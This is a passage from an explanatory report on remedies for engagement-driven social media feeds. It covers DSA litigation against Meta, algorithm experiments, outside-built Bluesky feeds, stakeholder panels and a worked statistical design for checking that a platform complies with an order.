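| Kenyan claim over killings | Victims, families and public-interest groups | A breach of rights and the platform's part in it | Outside support; over two years for jurisdiction alone | Potentially compensation and changes to ranking or moderation |

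The Dutch route was quick because Bits of Freedom could show the breach on a phone screen and didn't have to prove harm. It was still financially risky. Zenger told Jahangir that an organisation that loses may have to pay the platform's lawyers as well as its own. Bits of Freedom won, but the two Amsterdam courts awarded it only €6,840.47 in costs in total, and the appeal court did not grant its request for full reimbursement.

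A complaint to the Commission costs less and can lead to a decision for the whole EU, so it suits systemic risks that can't be traced to one person's loss. Zenger considers a court the better choice when people need a binding decision quickly. The two routes can run in parallel, as they did in his organisation's case, because national courts and regulators each have their own power to apply the DSA.

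The shopkeeper's choice depends mainly on whether the post is true. If it is false, the shopkeeper can ask for its removal now and may be able to use the June judgment to claim damages for its spread. The Frankfurt orders are a model for demanding information about what the company earned. If the post is true and lawful, none of these courts is likely to make the company rank it lower, even if the public gains little from seeing it again.

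## Choosing a remedy and checking that it was carried out

In August 2026, after a jury had imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta, a New Mexico judge found that the company's platforms had contributed substantially to a mental health crisis among the state's young people and ordered it to pay another $567 million. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) lists further measures, including warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. But the judge refused to order any change to the design of Meta's algorithms, according to *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* by the blogger rawveg (2026).

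A judge, regulator or platform can change what a feed promotes in several ways. The table orders them by how much they alter the ranking objective.

| Remedy | How it works | Who bears the cost | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of feed | Users can leave the profiled feed and stay out of it | The platform, which loses some viewing time | Make the alternative unattractive |
| Limit on repetition | The feed may show only so many similar items in a row | People who post on the restricted subject, and users who want more of it | Define "similar" narrowly, or space the items out |
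| Changed weights | One reaction counts for more or less | Authors whose posts draw that reaction | Raise the weight of a related reaction |
| Changed formula | The points combine differently, for example with a threshold | Authors who fall just short of the threshold | Set the threshold where it hardly affects what users see |
| Different target | The recommender maximises something other than engagement | The platform if people use it less, and authors who score badly on the new target | Choose a flattering measure, or give it little weight |
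| Different decision-maker | Users, outsiders or a panel set the trade-off | Whoever does the work, and groups that lose the vote | Keep the data, the default or the final say |

### Another feed, or a limit on repetition

Letting users choose their feed is the easiest remedy to order in the EU because the DSA already requires it. But few people change a default, and switching off X's ranking did not undo its effect on opinions. *Prototyping User Empowerment*, a People vs Big Tech brief, proposes nine interface changes to give users finer control, including over the signals that shape a feed, and recommends that platforms test them openly.

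Platforms may have a legal reason to give users more choice. In its September ruling on scam advertisements, the Frankfurt court contrasted Meta with services that "essentially leave the selection of displayed content to their users", naming Mastodon and Bluesky as examples. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, points out that the court wrongly thought Bluesky's feeds were purely chronological. He argues that letting users choose among algorithms could still help a service keep its hosting exemption, though no court has decided this.

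A limit on repetition applies to every user, including those who never open the settings. The evidence for such a limit comes mainly from studies of the problem. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) cites two Amnesty International studies which found that TikTok's feed could draw children who watched videos about mental health into depressive and suicidal content. Dittmer wants binding design rules instead of quick fixes. These studies support having some limit, but they can't establish whether a feed should stop after two similar videos or five.

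### New weights or a new formula

Facebook reduced the spread of falsehoods by weakening one component of its ranking. Li and Gao's simulation suggested that a reply threshold would do more than new weights. Outsiders have rarely been able to test a ranking change that an authority demanded, and the best example of such a test comes from advertising.

In 2022, Meta settled allegations by the US Justice Department that it distributed housing advertisements in a discriminatory way. Meta ranks competing advertisements by this formula:

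total value = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality score

Under the settlement, Meta compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with those eligible to see it. If the two groups differ too much in sex or estimated race, the system raises or lowers the bid for particular viewers to reduce the difference.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the same advertisements with and without this correction, in 36 pairs. In all 18 tests of race, the racial mix was off by more than 10% without the correction and by less than 10% with it. But the corrected advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six tests with a hair-product advertisement, both groups being compared saw it less with the correction.

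The researchers also tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The extra cost therefore came from how Meta implemented the settlement, so a platform's estimate of a remedy's cost deserves the same scrutiny as the remedy.

Changing the formula can also control the mix of subjects. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes the predicted probability that a reader will choose a news story and multiplies it by the target share of the story's category divided by that category's current share. If crime makes up 30% of predicted reading and the editors want 15%, the system halves each crime story's probability and then rescales the list. The model needs no retraining, and a setting from 0 to 1 controls how much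 of the correction to apply.

In tests on past data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, the method's ranking predicted readers' choices slightly better than before when the target was the mix of stories that editors had made available. It generally predicted them worse when every category had to get an equal share. The effect on accuracy depends on the target, so a publisher can't claim that "diversity" makes recommendations worse for readers until someone has specified the mix.

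Across all readers, the mix moved towards the target, but individual lists changed much less. When the target was the editors' mix, the average reader's top ten improved only from 3.80 to 3.42 on a measure where zero means a perfect match. A method that builds each list to fit the target reached 0.50. A platform could therefore satisfy an order about its average mix while some readers still received mostly crime.

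### A different target

The largest test of alternative targets ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, then measured how much more hostile they felt towards the other party than towards their own.

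| Alternative ranking | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts, such as those showing compassion or reasoning | Not significant |
| Promote constructive posts and demote insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of both parties | Not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties' supporters would probably value | Not significant |
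| Add news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how people rated their own party and the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, and the researchers tested ten outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. But Piccardi and colleagues' ten-day experiment found a shift of similar size. Neither experiment can show what a platform-wide change would do, though the researchers in the new one expect a larger effect.

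The fourth ranking comes closest to ranking by approval across political divides, a popular proposal for replacing engagement. The evidence here for this ranking alone is weak, although its estimated effect was in the same direction as the others. Under such a target, an activist whose posts appeal to only one side would lose part of their audience, even if the posts were accurate. A platform could also weaken the target by choosing a language model that predicts broad approval for almost anything.

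Time spent on the platforms changed little. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X, so a platform can't assume that its current ranking already maximises use. Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage reduced polarisation without significantly worsening users' experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

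Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced angry posts but might reinforce echo chambers. The *Better Feeds* report, which Cooper and Chapman describe, recommends long-term user value as the default target, meaning what people want for themselves when they have time to think. No comparable experiment shows how a large feed would change under that target. A platform could also define long-term value as whether people still use the app a year later, which would make engagement the target again.

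Cooper and Chapman propose adding holdouts, groups of users who don't receive a platform's changes, to the DSA's yearly risk assessments, its audits, and the assessments that platforms must make before launching risky features. A platform would then have to report when its changes had left users less satisfied than the holdout group, even if those users were spending more time in the app.

The DSA's articles on risk don't mention holdouts, so a regulator would need to ask for them or the law would need to change. If holdouts are required, platforms should also have to keep the same survey question and the same people in the group. Otherwise a platform could start a new holdout every month and never measure effects over a whole year.

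### Feeds that outsiders build

Since 2023, Bluesky has let anyone write a ranking algorithm and offer it to other users as a feed. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports interviews with 24 people who build these feeds and two who make tools for building them. It also analyses 88,302 feeds, counting the people who had liked a feed as its subscribers. About 39,000 feeds had no subscribers. The rest had a median of three, and only 121 had more than 1,000.

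Zhou and colleagues distinguish the power to host a feed, to curate it, and to contribute posts to it. On Bluesky, outsiders can do all three, but the company still has advantages. Its Discover feed can use data on clicks and views that most outsiders have never had, although Bluesky has begun to share more of it. The company also decides how easily new users find other people's feeds. One creator complained that new accounts saw the same top feeds as two years earlier.

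Most people who create feeds work unpaid. The owner of one of the largest news feeds earned an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 from advertisements in a year and gave away about half. Donations no longer cover the server costs of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds. An order that a large platform open its feed to outsiders should therefore also address access to data, the prominence of outside feeds and hosting costs, or few of the alternatives will last.

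While the researchers were finishing their paper, a personalised feed called "For You" became the most liked of these custom feeds. They see this as a sign that open networks can reproduce the old kind of algorithm. It may also show that people like personalised ranking and are happy to get it from someone other than the platform.

Outside feeds are also useful for experiments. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one that recommends academic papers on Bluesky. Researchers could use it to test controls that let users adjust a ranking, though its users may differ from those of other networks. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a system that lets people rerank a feed by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

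None of this gives the shopkeeper in the local feed much protection. Users could avoid the mocking stories, but someone else could build a feed full of them. A feed's creator can also ignore objections. One told Zhou and colleagues of keeping posts about the bombing of hospitals, despite the offence they might cause, because they were medically relevant. Readers who disagree can easily leave the feed, but the people in its posts have no way to remove themselves.

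### Panels and votes

The people affected could instead set the default together. WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues presented in 2019, is an early example from outside social media. It helped a charity in Pittsburgh decide where to send donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and organisations that received food compared pairs of possible deliveries. Software built a model of each participant's preferences and used it to cast a vote on their behalf for every donation.

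A similar vote could set the reply weight in the local feed. In this invented example, each group gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third.

| Setting | Readers | Authors | People written about | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reply weight at 13.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Cut it to 5.0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **4** |
| Cut it to 5.0 and demote accusations against private people | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

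If each group counts equally, the weight falls to 5.0. If every person counts equally and readers greatly outnumber the others, it stays at 13.5. The shopkeeper's preferred setting loses either way. Somebody has to decide how to count the votes before the vote is held, and that decision may affect the result more than the votes themselves. A panel would also need a way to protect people who face serious harm but are few in number.

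Recent proposals would involve people before there are options to vote on. Burke and colleagues suggest asking each group for its values, then turning these into measurable goals. A music provider that values income, for example, might aim for more classical music listeners. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand et al. (2025) want several groups to have real authority over every part of a recommender's design. They distinguish taking part in the design phase from full co-production, in which the groups are equal partners at every stage.

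*Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) proposes that a representative sample of citizens score news stories for their civic value, and that recommenders use the scores to reorder stories. The researchers had not yet run the survey when they published the plan. Most proposals of this kind are still designs, and there is little evidence about what would happen if a panel set the objective of a large commercial feed. Stray and colleagues listed such processes as an open problem in their 2022 survey of recommender design, and the problem is still largely unsolved.

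A platform can make a panel ineffective by choosing its members, withholding test results or treating its conclusions as advice. The panel should be able to see what each option did in an experiment. If the platform rejects the panel's choice, it should have to publish reasons that a regulator can review.

### The new trade-off can also be challenged

Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager* (2026) argues that judges do not understand the trade-offs in product design and that another judge might have reached different conclusions. The time limit supports part of this criticism because, as Techdirt notes, Meta would have to check every user's age to apply it to children, which would affect adults who were not part of the case.

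The criticism is a good reason for judges not to choose a reply weight on their own, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice to Meta alone. Meta's existing design is also a value judgement, made by people with a commercial interest in it. A court or regulator could order the platform to test several options, consult the people each one would disadvantage, and justify its choice by a fixed date. The authority would impose a specific setting only if the platform failed to do so.

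Any order should record its purpose, the alternatives considered and the groups it is expected to disadvantage, just as a platform should when it changes a ranking weight. If a limit on weight-loss videos reduces the audience of people who post about their recovery, they should be able to complain and have someone consider an exception. To avoid repeated disputes, the authority could reopen the order only at a review date or when someone presents new measurements.

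### How Bits of Freedom checked Meta

After the Dutch courts ordered Meta to make users' choice of feed easier to find and keep, Bits of Freedom had no way to inspect the company's systems. The organisation worked out beforehand what the changes could or should look like, then tested the apps repeatedly for months.

Meta introduced the changes in stages. Two months after many users had received them, at least 4% still had the old interface. If that share applied to Facebook's 9.9 million Dutch users, nearly 400,000 people would still have been waiting. Bits of Freedom asked whether Meta could shrink this group or shorten the delay, and got no useful answer. Staged releases are normal in software because they limit the damage from a mistake, but a court's deadline applies to every user it covers.

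Meta also regularly shows different versions of an interface to different users to find out which works best. When the testers saw something unexpected, they couldn't tell whether it was a test version, a bug or a sign that Meta had applied the orders to only some users. They relied on help from users, technical and legal experts, and other organisations.

A small team can easily miss such a group. If 4% of accounts still have the old interface, the chance that 20 randomly chosen accounts all have the new one is 0.96²⁰, or 44%. The team would need to check 74 accounts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one with the old interface.

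By late August 2026, Meta seemed to be complying with all the orders, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so in time. Bits of Freedom and its helpers had needed months to check a visible switch, and a change in a hidden weight would be much harder to check without records from the platform.

### What a reviewer needs to see

The Meta housing settlement set its metric and pass marks in advance. For example, the difference by sex had to stay within 10% for 91.7% of advertisements shown at least 1,000 times. An outside reviewer checks the figures every four months. Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent.

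However, the reviewer only recalculates results from summaries that Meta supplies. It has no access to the underlying records and runs no test advertisements. Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the metric:

- It counts how often an advertisement appears, not how many people see it. An advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.
- It gives every advertisement the same importance, so Meta could leave out the largest. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all appearances.

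They did not show that Meta had used either gap. But the results were worse when Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, without the settlement's pass marks. In a small test, the racial mix of advertisements in these categories was still off by more than 10%, close to the result with no correction.

New Mexico's order has weaker checks. The state asked for an independent monitor, and a compliance executive testified that one would slow down new safety features, according to *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026). The judge instead required Meta to submit written reports every six months, according to News From The States. A monitor could cause delay if it had to approve every change, but it could do much of its work by testing changes after launch. Since Meta has no deadline for the new measures, it could truthfully report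 for years that it was still working on them.

### A test for an order to halve runs of similar videos

Suppose a regulator orders a video platform to halve the runs of weight-loss videos it shows to people who have watched a few. The checkers could proceed as follows:

1. They fix the metric in the order. A run is five or more weight-loss videos in a row, as labelled by a classifier that neither side may change. The result is the share of test accounts that receive at least one run in a week.
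2. They measure a baseline before the platform changes anything. They set up 400 automated accounts that finish weight-loss videos and skip most others. If 120 accounts receive a run, the baseline is 30% and the limit is 15%.
3. After the change, they run 400 new accounts without telling the platform which ones they are. Afterwards, the platform discloses which version of the feed each account received.
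4. They keep a holdout of 200 further accounts, which the platform leaves on the old ranking. These accounts are also automated, so no vulnerable person has to go without protection.
5. The platform keeps dated records of its weights, filters and test versions, and of the share of users on each version.
6. The checkers repeat the test after the next model update, and once more without notice.

With 400 accounts, chance alone can move the result by several percentage points, so the order should state in advance how to read each outcome. The limits below use 95% confidence intervals.

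| Accounts that receive a run | Result |
|---|---|
| 47 or fewer (up to 11.75%) | Pass. The whole interval lies below 15% |
| 48 to 75 (12% to 18.75%) | Undecided. Test more accounts |
| 76 or more (at least 19%) | Fail. The whole interval lies above 15% |

A platform that only just reached 15% would usually get an undecided result. If it brought the true rate down to 10%, it would pass about nine times in ten. If the result stays undecided after a larger test, the regulator should neither penalize the platform for failure nor end its supervision.

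The holdout helps the checkers avoid crediting the platform for a change it didn't cause. If the share of holdout accounts with a run also fell from 30% to 16%, the reason might be that people are posting fewer weight-loss videos than in January. The checkers would then need to compare the new accounts with the holdout instead of with the old baseline.

Each version of the feed also needs its own result. Suppose half of the 400 accounts received version A and half version B, and runs appeared on five accounts in A and 42 in B. The total of 47 passes, but version B fails on its own because 21% of its accounts received a run. A version that serves only 4% of users is harder to test, since the checkers would need about 2,500 accounts to get 100 on it. They should use the platform's records for small groups, and recalculate the results from the original logs.

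Those logs are also necessary because automated accounts can't show how many real teenagers receive runs. The platform should calculate the same share for real users, by age group, and let the checkers verify it.

### When another signal restores the old result

A platform could pass this test by inserting a cat video after every fourth weight-loss video. No account would receive five in a row, but weight-loss videos could still make up 80% of the feed. The order should therefore also limit their total share. If they made up 24% of what the test accounts saw before the change, the limit would be 12%.

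An order that changes only a weight is even easier to get around. The invented formula for the TikTok dispute added 0.02 points per expected second of viewing and ranked a weight-loss video that the user had rejected above a cooking video. Suppose the regulator orders the platform to cut the viewing weight to 0.01, and a month later the platform adds a new signal worth 0.60 times the predicted chance that the user will finish the video.

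| | Weight loss | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Points for viewing, at the new weight | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Penalty for the user's rejection | −0.30 | 0 |
| **Score after the order** | **0.15** | **0.25** |
| Predicted chance of finishing | 70% | 30% |
| Points for finishing | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| **Score with the new signal** | **0.57** | **0.43** |

The viewing weight is still 0.01, as the regulator required, but the weight-loss video ranks first again. This can happen without anyone at the platform planning it, because engineers whose launches still depend on time spent will keep any signal that restores the lost viewing time.

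The regulator could reduce this risk by ordering the platform to achieve a specific result as well as change a weight, and to add that result to its launch metrics. A new signal that brought the runs back would then fail the launch test before it reached all users. If it launched anyway, the repeat test might find runs on 88 of 400 accounts, and the checkers could use the dated records to find when the platform added the finishing signal. They could then have that signal switched off for half of the test accounts and see whether the runs stopped.
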